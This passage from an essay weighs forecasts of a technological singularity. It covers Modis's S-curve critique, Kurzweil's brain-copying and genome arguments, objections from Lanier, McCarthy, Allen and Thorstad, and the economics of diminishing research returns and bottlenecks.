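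A bigger problem is that people remember recent events better than distant ones. Someone once told Modis he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the Internet. If historians choose a few events from the past century, a few from the past thousand years and a few from the past million, the gaps between events will shrink towards the present whether or not change has sped up. A historian in the year 1000 might have drawn much the same curve, steepest around the year 1000. Modis concluded that this bias alone could explain the pattern.

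Modis also worked out what the pattern would imply if it were real. He assumed that all milestones are equally important and defined importance as the amount of change a milestone brings, multiplied by the time until the next one, so a shorter gap means more change. When he fitted an exponential to the change per milestone, each milestone brought about twice as much change as the one before, so each gap was about half as long. As in Yudkowsky's series, the shrinking gaps end on a particular date. By 2022 there should have been a new milestone every six days, with infinite change less than a year later.

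Modis revisited these forecasts in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. The exponential curve had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he saw none. His alternative curve, on which the rate of change peaked in the 1990s, puts the next milestone around 2033, and he suggested it might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and biotechnology. Many people would now date such an advance in AI to the early 2020s, which is too late for the exponential and too early for the alternative. The data are too weak to put much trust in either curve.

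### S-curves

Modis's main objection was that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply until they run out of grass. Their numbers follow a logistic curve, or S-curve, on which growth depends both on the size X already reached and on the room left below a ceiling M:

dX/dt = αX × (1 − X/M)

While X is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As X nears M, growth slows towards zero. At first, the curve is hard to tell apart from an exponential. When X has reached 13 per cent of M, the corresponding exponential is only 15 per cent higher than X.

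Modis used this to estimate how much growth was left. He reasoned that a process cannot seriously affect society before it reaches about 10 per cent of its ceiling, and compared it at that early stage to a seedling that a rabbit can still eat. He then looked at how far three famous trends had risen when they began to matter. American oil production was at about 7 per cent of its ceiling when cars had replaced horses, world population was at about 8 per cent when its explosion began, and Moore's law was at about 12 per cent in his own day. If Kurzweil's trends had reached their knee, they had at most a fourteenfold increase ahead of them, which Modis did not find alarming.

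The ceiling is the weak point in this argument. The ceiling for oil was clear in hindsight, but Modis had to assume one for computers, and he expected the number of transistors on a chip to grow at most eightfold from its level around 2012. Computing power per dollar is a different measure, but at one doubling every two and a half years it has grown almost fiftyfold since then. His other forecasts did no better. He thought the Internet rush was over for the time being and that use outside the United States and Europe would level off at 33 per cent of the population, but most people there are now online. His two fits to world population also disagree. The fit that starts in 1900 levels off below 10 billion, and the one that starts at the time of Christ levels off at 1.75 trillion.

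Kurzweil replied in the same volume that he had made the point about S-curves himself, and that computing had kept growing past the end of each one by moving to a new technology. He argued that the ceilings on oil, population and national income were irrelevant because these are not information technologies. He accepted that physics sets a final limit to computing, but put it trillions of times above the 2012 level.

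Modis had two answers to this. Successive S-curves form a larger S-curve with its own ceiling, and growth slows between them. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis (2011) describes these slow periods as lulls in which things "regroup and reorganize themselves", and in his later chapter he expected a lull of about twenty years for microchips. He is right that a series of S-curves need not add up to a smooth exponential. They do so only if each new technology arrives on time and multiplies performance by about as much as the last, and five technologies are too few to establish this as a rule.

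Neither Kurzweil's nor Modis's forecast fully fits the record since 2012. Computing power per dollar has improved much more slowly than Kurzweil expected, while Modis expected a lull and AI chips boomed instead. Modis also predicted that people would stop wanting more computing power, as they had stopped wanting faster cars, but there is little sign of that so far. He expected computing power to level off at least 25 orders of magnitude below the 10^50 calculations per second in Kurzweil's forecasts. If he meant the world total, the limit would be at most 10^25 calculations per second, about the combined capacity of all human brains on the central estimate. Machine capacity would then stop growing near the middle of the bend.

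The rise could be sudden even if growth in computing follows an S-curve. The machine share of total thinking capacity follows a logistic curve from nearly zero to nearly 100 per cent, even when machine capacity grows exponentially. How sudden the rise is depends on whether computing reaches its ceiling before the share curve bends upward or well after, and on how fast machine capacity grows in the meantime. On the central estimate of the brain's capacity, machines had about 1 per cent of the total in autumn 2026. If their capacity keeps doubling every nine months, they will have 10 per cent in spring 2029 and 90 per cent in early 2034, less than five years later. If the doubling time lengthens to two and a half years because spending stops growing, the rise from 10 to 90 per cent will take about sixteen years.

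## Does computing power measure thinking?

Machines could do 90 per cent of the world's calculations and still do very little of its thinking. Every crossover date is based on counting an operation in a chip as equal to one in a brain, but what a computer achieves also depends on its program. In his 2001 talk for Edge, Kurzweil said that most observers accepted his hardware forecast and doubted only the software, without which people would have "an extremely fast calculator". In his 2005 book, which AI Impacts quotes, he called hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient".

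The writer Kevin Kelly accused Kurzweil of crudely comparing neurons with transistors. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil called this an oversimplification, because he had based his estimates on programs that reproduce what parts of the brain do. That is a fair defence of using computing power as the unit, but such estimates assume that the machine already has the right program. The world's total computing power is therefore an upper limit on how much thinking its machines could do, and they may do far less.

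### Copying the brain

Kurzweil expected to get the program from the brain. In AI Impacts' reconstruction, he argued in 2005 that the resolution of brain scanners doubles every year, that databases of scans and models double about as fast, and that researchers soon turn the new data into working models. He concluded that by the end of the 2020s a computer would pass the Turing test, meaning that a judge holding typed conversations couldn't tell it from a person. In 2001 he had allowed thirty years for a complete map of the brain and a mathematical model of every region. A machine based on these models could learn as a child does, so nobody would have to write down what an adult knows. It might get through twenty years of education in a few weeks or days.

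AI Impacts objected that Kurzweil predicted fast progress in software without measuring that progress in years or comparing it with progress in hardware. Doubling a scanner's resolution gives researchers more detail but may not double their understanding. Kurzweil also cited implants for deafness and Parkinson's disease as proof that engineers could already replace parts of the brain, but neither device requires much knowledge of how a brain thinks. The deafness implant sends signals into the auditory nerve, and the Parkinson's implant sends electrical pulses into a malfunctioning circuit.

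Yudkowsky criticized Kurzweil for a different reason in 2002. He thought people who understood intelligence might build AI earlier, without copying a brain, and that Kurzweil left this out because a single route was easier to defend on television.

### The genome argument

To show that engineers could cope with the brain's complexity, Kurzweil looked at the instructions for growing one. The human genome holds about six billion bits of information:

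6 × 10^9 bits ÷ 8 = 7.5 × 10^8 bytes

Kurzweil rounded the size of the genome to 800 million bytes. Much of the genome is repetitive, and he claimed that conventional data compression would reduce it to 23 million bytes, a small fraction of the size of Microsoft Word. An adult brain is about a million times more complicated than that. Kurzweil's explanation was that the genome sets up a process that wires each region partly at random. As the child deals with the world, useful connections grow stronger and many of the others die out. The genome therefore limits how complicated the brain's initial design can be, and most of the remaining complexity comes from learning.

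The figure of 23 million bytes is doubtful because it requires the genome to shrink more than thirtyfold. Kurzweil's example of repetition was a sequence called Alu, which he said occurs 300,000 times. At about 300 letters each, these copies make up 90 million of the genome's three billion letters, or 3 per cent. Ordinary compression programs hardly shrink DNA, and specialised ones save only about a fifth. A better argument for a small figure is that most of the genome seems to have little or no function. Even the whole genome would fit easily on a cheap phone, and if only a tenth of it matters, 75 million bytes are left, which is still a modest amount of software.

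The more serious objection is that a genome does not describe a working brain. Most of what biologists can read in it concerns which proteins a cell makes and when. Physics determines how those proteins fold, and they can build something only in the conditions that a living cell and a growing embryo provide. An engineer with only the 23 million bytes would have to simulate all that chemistry or find a substitute for it. Similarly, a pianist who has learned the Moonlight Sonata needs only its title to play it, but the sonata contains far more information than the title. The biologist PZ Myers harshly attacked Kurzweil in 2010 over a talk on reverse-engineering the brain, although according to Science 2.0, Myers relied mainly on a journalist's account of the talk.

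The genome argument makes it plausible that the basic design of an intelligent machine is small enough for people to understand. But a short program can take a very long time to find, so the argument doesn't help predict the date of the Singularity.

### Faster computers and bad software

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, doubted that software would improve along with hardware. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) called software's failure to do so the "Great Shame" of computer science. His example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop for searching. The indexing took an hour around 1990, but by 2000 it ran all night, even though his laptop was much faster.

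A faster computer can't always handle a proportionally larger problem, because the work often grows faster than the problem. If the work rises with the square of the problem's size, a computer that becomes a million times faster can handle a problem a thousand times larger in the same time. If each extra item doubles the work, it can handle only about twenty more items, since 2^20 is about a million. Lanier added that disks had grown faster than the connections to them, and that old code accumulates in large programs and causes trouble when programmers add to it. He also thought software was brittle, because a small error can stop a program completely. He predicted that if hardware kept improving for decades and software stayed mediocre, almost everybody alive would end up maintaining computers, on "a planet of helpdesks". In *Postscript Re* (2000), he described the general point as a distinction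 between quantity and quality, which he thought Kurzweil missed.

In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) answered that software had improved dramatically. In 1985, $5,000 bought a speech recognition program that knew a thousand words, needed three hours of training and could not follow continuous speech. By 2001, Kurzweil wrote, a much better one cost $50. He knew this market from building a company in it. But Lanier had already granted speech recognition and translation as exceptions, and a few good examples don't show whether software in general was improving.

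Kurzweil's reply about how work increases with the size of a problem was stronger. He pointed out that the brain keeps up with the world even though its connections work at least ten million times more slowly than electronic circuits. There must therefore be methods for seeing, speaking and planning that do not become hopelessly slow as the problem grows. Lanier could accept that such methods exist and still ask who would find them.

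### The missing ideas

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name in the 1950s, thought nobody could say when human-level AI would arrive. In *The Reality Club*, by Sawyer and McCarthy (2002), a page of responses to Kurzweil's Edge talk, he agreed that it would come and revolutionize society, but said it needed fundamental conceptual advances that might take five years or five hundred. He was disappointed that Kurzweil made "cheerleading predictions" without working on the technical problems himself.

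McCarthy also denied that progress was accelerating. He argued that nineteenth-century inventions, such as railways, the telegraph, anaesthetics and electric light, had changed people's lives more than those of the twentieth century. As a test, he suggested going without each century's products for a month. Computers do badly on this test, but so do antibiotics, because most people miss them only when they are ill.

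Vinge shared some of these doubts, having ranked failure to master complex software as the second likeliest outcome in 1998.

The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson was more pessimistic. In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), he recalled trying to write an intelligent program when he was twelve. He finished the user interface and the part that split sentences into words, but got stuck on the part that was supposed to understand the question. Working in AI research later left him with a similar impression, that researchers could not yet answer much easier questions they would probably have to answer first. If forced to guess, he would have said human-level AI was many centuries or millennia away.

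Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far off. He wrote that heavier-than-air flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years away or impossible even when they were five years away. He did not defend Kurzweil either, since he thought Moore's law was useless for predicting a research breakthrough. Yudkowsky had the stronger argument, because a person who cannot see how to solve a problem has little basis for saying whether the solution is near or a thousand years away.

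### The complexity brake

Other critics accepted for the sake of argument that researchers would study the brain closely, but doubted that they would understand it. The AI researcher Drew McDermott published *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006) in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. According to Proulx's (2007) summary, McDermott argued that Kurzweil had not proved that a Singularity was coming, that scanning a brain into a computer would not explain human intelligence, and that machines could not improve themselves without limit.

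In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves called this kind of doubt the "complexity brake". AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* outlines their argument that the software for human-level AI could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating brains, or from building something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045 would require science to speed up enormously, but they expected it to slow down. In a passage quoted in Kling's *The Complexity Brake*, they argued that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. A chip contains billions of identical transistors, but evolution has shaped each structure in the brain for a particular job. In another passage, quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they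 wrote that the brain's neural structure was getting harder to understand as researchers learned more. If so, data could grow exponentially while understanding grows slowly.

Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen seemed not to have read the 2005 book whose title he had borrowed. Kurzweil gave a fuller answer in his next book, which Ridley found persuasive. Besides the genome argument, he held that the brain repeats basic circuits for recognizing patterns perhaps 300 million times. He also cited a study by Van Wedeen of Harvard Medical School, which found that many of the brain's fibres run at right angles, like the streets of Manhattan. This reasonably answers the contrast with transistors, because if the circuits are nearly alike, scientists need to work out the design only once. They would still have to discover what each of the 300 million copies had learned, unless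 they let a machine learn for itself.

Other writers thought understanding was unnecessary. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that people can scan and simulate a system without knowing how it works. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who found McDermott's arguments "wanting", suggested in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007) that AI might first reach human level in virtual worlds, without simulating the brain. For example, talking parrots in the online game Second Life could learn to use language from conversations with many thousands of players.

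### How capable systems arrived

Capable AI came from training large artificial neural networks on data, not from copying a brain or from the parrots becoming intelligent. Such a network is a long series of simple calculations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. Its design is loosely based on neurons. During training, a computer compares the network's output with the right answer and changes every weight slightly to reduce the error, then repeats this an enormous number of times.

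Researchers had the main ingredients by the late 1980s, when neural networks could read handwritten digits. In 2012 a team at the University of Toronto trained a much larger network on 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two graphics cards made for video games. The network was allowed five guesses at what each picture showed, and all five were wrong for 15 per cent of pictures, compared with 26 per cent for the best rival method. The team had some new ideas, but the hardware and the photographs were the larger change.

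Language models followed. They learn to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that the average prediction error L fell in a regular way as they increased the computation C used in training:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times more computation reduced the error by about 11 per cent, because 10^(−0.05) is 0.89. The rule held as training computation grew by a factor of millions. This is the best evidence that computing power measures something about thinking. However, L is an average over all kinds of text, and particular abilities can be far above or below it.

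OpenAI's GPT-3, released in the same year, had 175 billion weights and performed about 3.5 × 10^11 operations for each piece of a word. After seeing a few worked examples, it added two-digit numbers almost perfectly, but it got only about 80 per cent of three-digit sums right and about 10 per cent of five-digit ones. A pocket calculator does such sums perfectly with a tiny fraction of the operations.

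Ability remained uneven as the models improved. In July 2025 Google DeepMind gave a version of its Gemini model the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, in ordinary language and under the contestants' time limit. The model solved five of the six, enough for a gold medal. Earlier that year Anthropic had let its model Claude run a small shop in the company's office for about a month, with tools to search the web and write to customers. The model sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, let people talk it into discounts, and lost money. Newer models are better at both mathematics and practical work, so neither result marks the present limit. But few people who can win a mathematics medal would fail to notice that they were selling at a loss, so the results do show how badly a single number can describe a system.

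Better software also gets more out of the same hardware, about ten times more each year on MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate.

### Who was right?

Kurzweil and Moravec were right that hardware had held AI back. An old method became far more capable once it had enough computing power, much as Moravec had argued in 1976. Kurzweil was also right to expect machines that recognize patterns and learn rather than follow rules written by hand.

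He was wrong about where the software would come from. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many. Wiring alone also doesn't explain behaviour, as McDermott would have expected. Biologists published the connections of a roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986 and still can't fully explain its behaviour from them. Allen and Greaves therefore seem to have been right about neuroscience. But AI developers took another of the routes the pair listed, building something from scratch, and they understand their trained networks only poorly.

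The genome argument has held up better than the plan it was meant to support. A programmer can write a small language model and its training code in a few hundred lines, using standard software libraries. Nearly everything a large model can do depends on its weights, which in GPT-3 filled about 350 billion bytes. A short design can therefore grow into something far more complicated by learning, though researchers needed decades to find one that worked.

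McCarthy's refusal to give a date looks wise. It is hard to say whether the ideas behind language models are the fundamental advances he had in mind, because he did not describe what was missing. Aaronson's estimate of centuries or millennia now looks much too long. In 2022 he took leave from his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI.

Lanier was right in one sense, because nobody ever learned to write an intelligent program line by line. But he had mocked the hope that software would become smart without people writing it, and training roughly achieved this. Training also changed how software fails. A language model handles spelling mistakes and vague questions that would have stopped an older program, but it can give a wrong answer in fluent prose.

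### A million minds or one fast one

Suppose that the software is as good as a human mind. The same computing power could still produce very different abilities, depending on its use. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms that a superhuman mind could take:

- A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing one.
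- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

Kurzweil's imaginary scientists, who were numerous, fast and brilliant all at once, combined the three. A task that nobody can divide shows why it helps to keep them apart. Start with 2, square it, divide by 77 and keep the remainder. Then do the same with the result, a million times. The first steps are:

2 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → …

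Each step needs the answer from the step before, so a second person can't start in the middle. The table assumes that an ordinary mind does one squaring a second and never looks for a pattern. The last column is for a million unrelated squarings, which people can divide among themselves.

| | Squarings per second | A million in a chain | A million separate ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary mind | 1 | 11.6 days | 11.6 days |
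| A million ordinary minds | 1,000,000 | 11.6 days | 1 second |
| One mind a million times faster | 1,000,000 | 1 second | 1 second |
| One better mind at ordinary speed | 1 | about 5 seconds | 11.6 days |

The better mind notices that the fifth result is the same as the first, so the results repeat every four steps. Since a million is divisible by four, the last result is the same as the fourth, 9. This mind has a millionth of the crowd's capacity but finishes the chain about 200,000 times faster. On the separate squarings, which have no pattern, it is no better than anybody else.

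The pattern becomes impossible to spot with larger numbers. In 1999 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest published a puzzle of this kind with nearly 80 trillion squarings and a divisor of more than 600 digits. He expected it to take 35 years. The Belgian programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019, after about three and a half years on an ordinary processor. Using a million such processors would not have been faster. Anyone who knew the two prime numbers that Rivest had multiplied to make the divisor could have solved it with little more than two thousand squarings.

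Vinge made a similar distinction in the posts that Finney and colleagues exchanged in 1998. He thought that a human mind copied into a computer and run faster would have only "weak superhumanity", because the mind itself would not become much greater. Damien Sullivan, who regarded companies as superhuman intelligences, admitted that a company can analyze a decision more thoroughly than any individual could and still choose foolishly because its chief executive is stupid or has the wrong data.

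Aaronson doubted that a mind could be so different in quality from ours that humans could not understand it at all. Above a fairly low threshold, every computer can simulate every other, given enough time and memory. He therefore thought that people could follow a mind ten thousand times faster than theirs by watching events "in extreme slow motion". His point about computers is a mathematical fact, but a person with pencil and paper, doing one operation a second, would need about 32 million years to work through one second of a mind that performs 10^15 operations a second. Somebody would also have to supply that mind's program first, and following each step would not be enough to understand the idea behind the steps.

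The chips of late 2026 could in principle match 80 million human brains, on the central estimate of how much computation a brain does. That could mean 80 million minds at human speed or 80 minds running a million times faster. In practice, developers can trade the number of minds for speed only within limits, because the parts of a large model need one another's results before they can continue. Developers can easily run more copies of a model by adding chips, but making one copy think a million times faster is much harder.

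## Does more thinking bring proportionally faster progress?

A thousand times as much thinking would probably speed up progress, but by far less than a thousand times. Researchers duplicate one another's work, easy discoveries run out, and many experiments take just as long no matter how smart the researcher is. Progress could still become very fast if the amount of thinking grew quickly enough to make up for these limits, which are much more severe in some fields than in others.

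### The idea equation

Economists often describe progress with an equation like this one:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × S^λ × A^(−β)

The left side is the percentage growth rate of technology, A. On the right, S is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers achieve twice as much, but if λ is 1/2, achieving twice as much takes four times as many researchers. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. When λ is 1, each doubling of technology takes 2^β times as much work as the one before. Kremer's model of population and invention is the case where λ is 1 and β is 0, so ideas never get harder to find.

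Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated β at about 3 for the American economy as a whole. Suppose that technology has been growing by 2 per cent a year when research effort suddenly rises a thousandfold and stays there. With λ at 1 and β at 3, technology after t years is:

A = (1 + 3 × 0.02 × 1,000 × t)^(1/3)

After ten years, A = 601^(1/3) = 8.4

At the old pace, an 8.4-fold improvement would have taken about 107 years. A thousand times the effort therefore makes progress about eleven times faster over the decade. Nearly 70 of those 107 years of progress come in the first year, while the extra researchers work through the easier ideas. In the tenth year technology grows by only about 3.5 per cent, less than twice the old rate, even though effort is still a thousand times greater. If λ is 1/2, the decade brings only about 50 years of progress.

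A single large increase in thinking therefore produces a surge of progress that fades, and progress stays rapid only if effort keeps growing. With λ at 1 and β at 3, effort that doubles every year eventually makes technology double every three years. This would be extraordinary by historical standards, but much slower than the growth in effort.

### The price of a doubling

Bloom and colleagues looked at industries, products and firms, and found that research effort was rising while each unit of effort achieved less. Their best-known example is Moore's law. Doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so spending on expensive equipment counts as extra researchers.

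If density doubled every two years between 1971 and 2014, it doubled about 21 times, and each doubling took about 14 per cent more effort than the one before. That makes β only about 0.2 for chips. Ideas for better chips became harder to find, but slowly compared with how much the chips improved.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to calling this "harder". Chips became about 32 million times as dense over the period, so the latest doubling added about 32 million times as many components as the first. Even if it needed 25 times as many researchers, the post's figure, each of them achieved far more than a researcher in 1970. The objection to the word is fair, but Kurzweil's forecasts depend on how long a doubling takes, so the relevant measure for them is the effort needed per doubling.

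The same figures could also support a runaway. Suppose that machines do all the research on chips, and that their research effort doubles whenever density doubles. Each doubling needs 14 per cent more work than the last but has twice as much effort behind it, so it takes only 0.57 times as long. If the first takes two years, the series is:

24 + 13.7 + 7.9 + 4.5 + … = 56 months

Yudkowsky's version of this series, which had no diminishing returns, took 48 months, so an eighteenfold fall in research productivity postpones the infinity by only eight months. With β at 3, progress slows down instead. Each doubling needs eight times as much work as the one before but has only twice as much effort behind it, so it takes four times as long. The dividing line between speeding up and slowing down is where each doubling takes exactly twice the work of the last.

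Diminishing returns therefore do not rule out an explosion. But this calculation for chips leaves out factories, which take years to build. It also assumes that machines do all the research and that a machine with twice as many components does twice as much research.

The AI researcher Toby Walsh described a much harsher form of diminishing returns in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). If each generation of AI gains only half as much intelligence as the one before, an AI can improve itself forever without becoming more than twice as intelligent. Yudkowsky's series also halves at each step, but he halved the time each doubling takes rather than the gain in intelligence. Walsh thought that most AI systems so far had shown diminishing returns, with early improvements coming easily and later ones being very difficult. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), Yampolskiy went through Walsh's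 six arguments and reached similar conclusions, though he thought a Singularity more likely. Neither series is a law of nature, and choosing between them requires measurements like those Bloom and colleagues made.

### Innovations per person

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, argued in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005) that innovation was already in decline. He took 7,198 events since the Dark Ages from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each year by world population. A bell-shaped curve fitted to the results peaks in 1873. American patents per head peaked around 1916. Huebner calculated that technology had reached 85 per cent of its economic limit by 2004. He expected that by 2024 the rate of innovation per person would be below the best rate of the Dark Ages.

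*Entering a dark age of innovation* (Adler, 2005) reported that Kurzweil dismissed Huebner's list of events as arbitrary. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler wanted to track capabilities instead, such as the speed of transport and the cost of computation. Huebner admitted that his list was subjective but thought it useful as long as its compilers applied the same standard throughout. They probably didn't, since the list has 37 separate entries for space shuttle missions. Huebner pointed out that removing such minor entries would make the recent decline steeper. That is true, but a history book has limited room, so its compilers can't keep adding pages in proportion to the number of inventions.

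The patent figures avoid this problem, but the number of patents also depends on law and business practice. Bailey (2005), in *Creative Accounting*, noted that by 1999 American patents per head had recovered to 75 per cent of their 1915 rate.

John Smart accepted Huebner's findings but thought that innovation increasingly took place inside computers, where people no longer noticed it. Huebner answered that an event historians of technology do not notice is probably minor. This is a poor answer for an industry like chip-making, where thousands of small improvements add up to a very large one. Another critic, Modis (2005), argued in *Discussion of Huebner Article* that the people who produce innovations were a shrinking share of world population. If so, dividing the number of innovations by the whole population makes innovators look less productive than they were.

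Even if we accept Huebner's count, it does not show that innovation is ending. His fitted curve implies about 22 events in 1873, and his data suggest about 40 a year around 2000, so the yearly total nearly doubled while population grew about four and a half times. The idea equation can produce such diminishing returns without any limit to technology. Huebner found a limit because he fitted a bell curve, which always has a finite area under it.

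Huebner's other explanation was that innovation was approaching the limits of the human brain, and he suggested that AI might then raise the rate again. A limit to technology would stop machines as well as people, whereas a limit to the brain would be a reason to expect machines to make a large difference. His data don't show which explanation is right.

### When thinking is only part of the work

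Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem without experiments. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his website The Technium, he imagines a smarter-than-human AI appearing in 2045 and says "not much" would happen the next day. The AI could read every paper on ageing and still not know how cells age, because nobody has yet done the necessary experiments. More intelligence wouldn't make a cell's metabolism run faster. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would also learn nothing new about particles without a collider.

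For example, Moderna and American government scientists designed a COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020, within days of the virus's genome being published. American regulators authorized it eleven months later, after a trial with 30,000 volunteers. If a machine had designed the vaccine instantly, people would have had it a few days earlier.

In computing, a rule called Amdahl's law describes this problem. If a share s of the work can go F times faster and the rest can't go any faster, the whole job speeds up by:

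1 ÷ [(1 − s) + s/F]

The table shows the result when machines do their share of the work a thousand times faster.

| Share of the work that machines speed up | Whole job speeds up by |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 91 times |
| 99.9% | 500 times |
| 100% | 1,000 times |

Even faster machines would hardly change the first two rows. The share of the work that machines can take over matters most, and the last few per cent matter more than all the rest. Kelly's argument is therefore strong against a Singularity that arrives overnight, but it does not rule out research going ten or even a hundred times faster.

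Economists call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". In a 2019 study, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed that growth can stay modest even after machines have taken over most tasks, because essential tasks that are hard to improve limit output. *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a recent working paper by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, applies this idea to the future. In its model, machines gradually take over both production and research, and growth accelerates. Yet output is only about 4 per cent higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and about 19 per cent higher in 2060. The model is based on the history of automation in the United States, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if machines learned nearly all the remaining mental tasks within a few years.

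The economist John Quiggin, posting as John Q (2005), raised a related question about demand in *The singularity and the knife-edge*. He supposed that computing would become a thousand times cheaper over twenty years and described two possible results. Computers might do much the same things as before at almost no cost, and so contribute less and less to growth. Or digital technology might take over one activity after another, and each would then improve as fast as computers do. His example was communications, where productivity had grown by 4 or 5 per cent a year for decades before technical progress jumped to about 70 per cent a year around 1990.

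Which result follows depends on the elasticity of demand, meaning how strongly purchases respond to price. Suppose the price of computing halves:

Elasticity 1.5: purchases rise 2^1.5 = 2.8 times, so spending rises by 41 per cent

Elasticity 0.5: purchases rise 2^0.5 = 1.4 times, so spending falls by 29 per cent

Computing takes a growing share of the economy in the first case and a shrinking share in the second. Steady growth of about 3 per cent a year continues only if the elasticity stays very close to one, so Quiggin called this a knife-edge. In 2005 he thought the elasticity was slightly above one. Epoch AI estimates that investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching 1 per cent of world output, which suggests that the elasticity is now well above one for AI computing, though investors are buying partly in the hope of future demand.

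Robb Lutton, a reader of Quiggin's post whose company sold image-processing software to printers, gave an everyday example of a weak link. He wrote that the speed of their work had doubled about once a decade rather than every two years. He added that memory and disks had not kept up with processors, and that most of the improvement had come from better software.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

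In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) combined several of these objections into the fullest philosophical case against runaway growth. He argued against the claim that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are vastly more intelligent than people, not against claims about the world's total thinking capacity. He granted, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a meaningful concept and that machines may come close to the human level. His argument has five steps.

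1. Sustained, accelerating growth is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence. Growth of 2 per cent a year takes almost 350 years to multiply intelligence by a thousand, and even doubling every two years takes twenty. Most defenders therefore assume hyperbolic growth.
2. Good ideas become harder to find, as fish do in a pond once people have caught the easy ones. A billion dollars of research produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Thorstad argued that the difficulty lies in the problem, so machines will face it too.
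3. One bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process. Mines, factories and power stations will not all become thousands of times more efficient overnight.
4. Physics and resources set limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a chip factory costs billions of dollars.
5. Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil, exponential growth in computing brought at best steady, linear gains.

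Thorstad noted that the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which he found implausible.

He then examined two opposing arguments. The philosopher David Chalmers had claimed that when intelligence increases, the ability to design intelligent systems always increases at least proportionally. His evidence was Alan Turing, who was only somewhat more capable than an average person but helped to invent the computer. Thorstad answered that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. He added that many people of the time were probably more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer. The example therefore fails to support the claim, and Chalmers offered little else in its favor.

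Nick Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* was more detailed. He wrote the growth of intelligence as a fraction:

rate of change of intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Recalcitrance is the amount of skilled design effort needed for each extra unit of intelligence. Bostrom supposed that it falls as intelligence rises, which would lead to hyperbolic growth. He based this on Moore's law, assuming that computers had doubled in capacity every eighteen months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad objected that the effort had risen eighteenfold, and concluded that recalcitrance had been rising.

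That conclusion does not follow for hardware, because the eighteenfold rise is in the effort needed for a doubling, while Bostrom defined recalcitrance as the effort needed for a unit. A doubling in the 2010s added millions of times more transistors than one in the early 1970s, so the effort needed for each additional transistor fell enormously. With β at 0.2, recalcitrance falls almost as fast as Bostrom assumed. Thorstad's case therefore depends on his fifth step, that intelligence lags far behind hardware.

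The evidence for that step depends on the scale used to measure thinking. Chess ratings, for instance, are logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent, and another 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten again. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the ratio. It isn't obvious whether the rating or the ratio better represents intelligence. For the speed of history, the useful measure would be how much research a system can do, which chess ratings don't measure.

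Thorstad's demand for strong evidence is reasonable for the claim that AI will become thousands of times more intelligent within months. He did not try to refute weaker economic claims about AI, which he thought contentious but worth serious consideration. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to Thorstad and other philosophical critics, takes a similar position. It concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that AI systems could credibly improve themselves enough in a short time to matter for safety.

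### Ways round the bottlenecks

Simulation can sometimes replace a slow experiment. In 2020 Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements, which can take months. This partly vindicates the people Kelly was criticizing, since one scenario he mocked begins with an AI solving protein folding in a few hours. But AlphaFold had learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over some fifty years. Kelly agreed that simulations would speed up science but insisted that somebody would still have to test them against real cells in real time.

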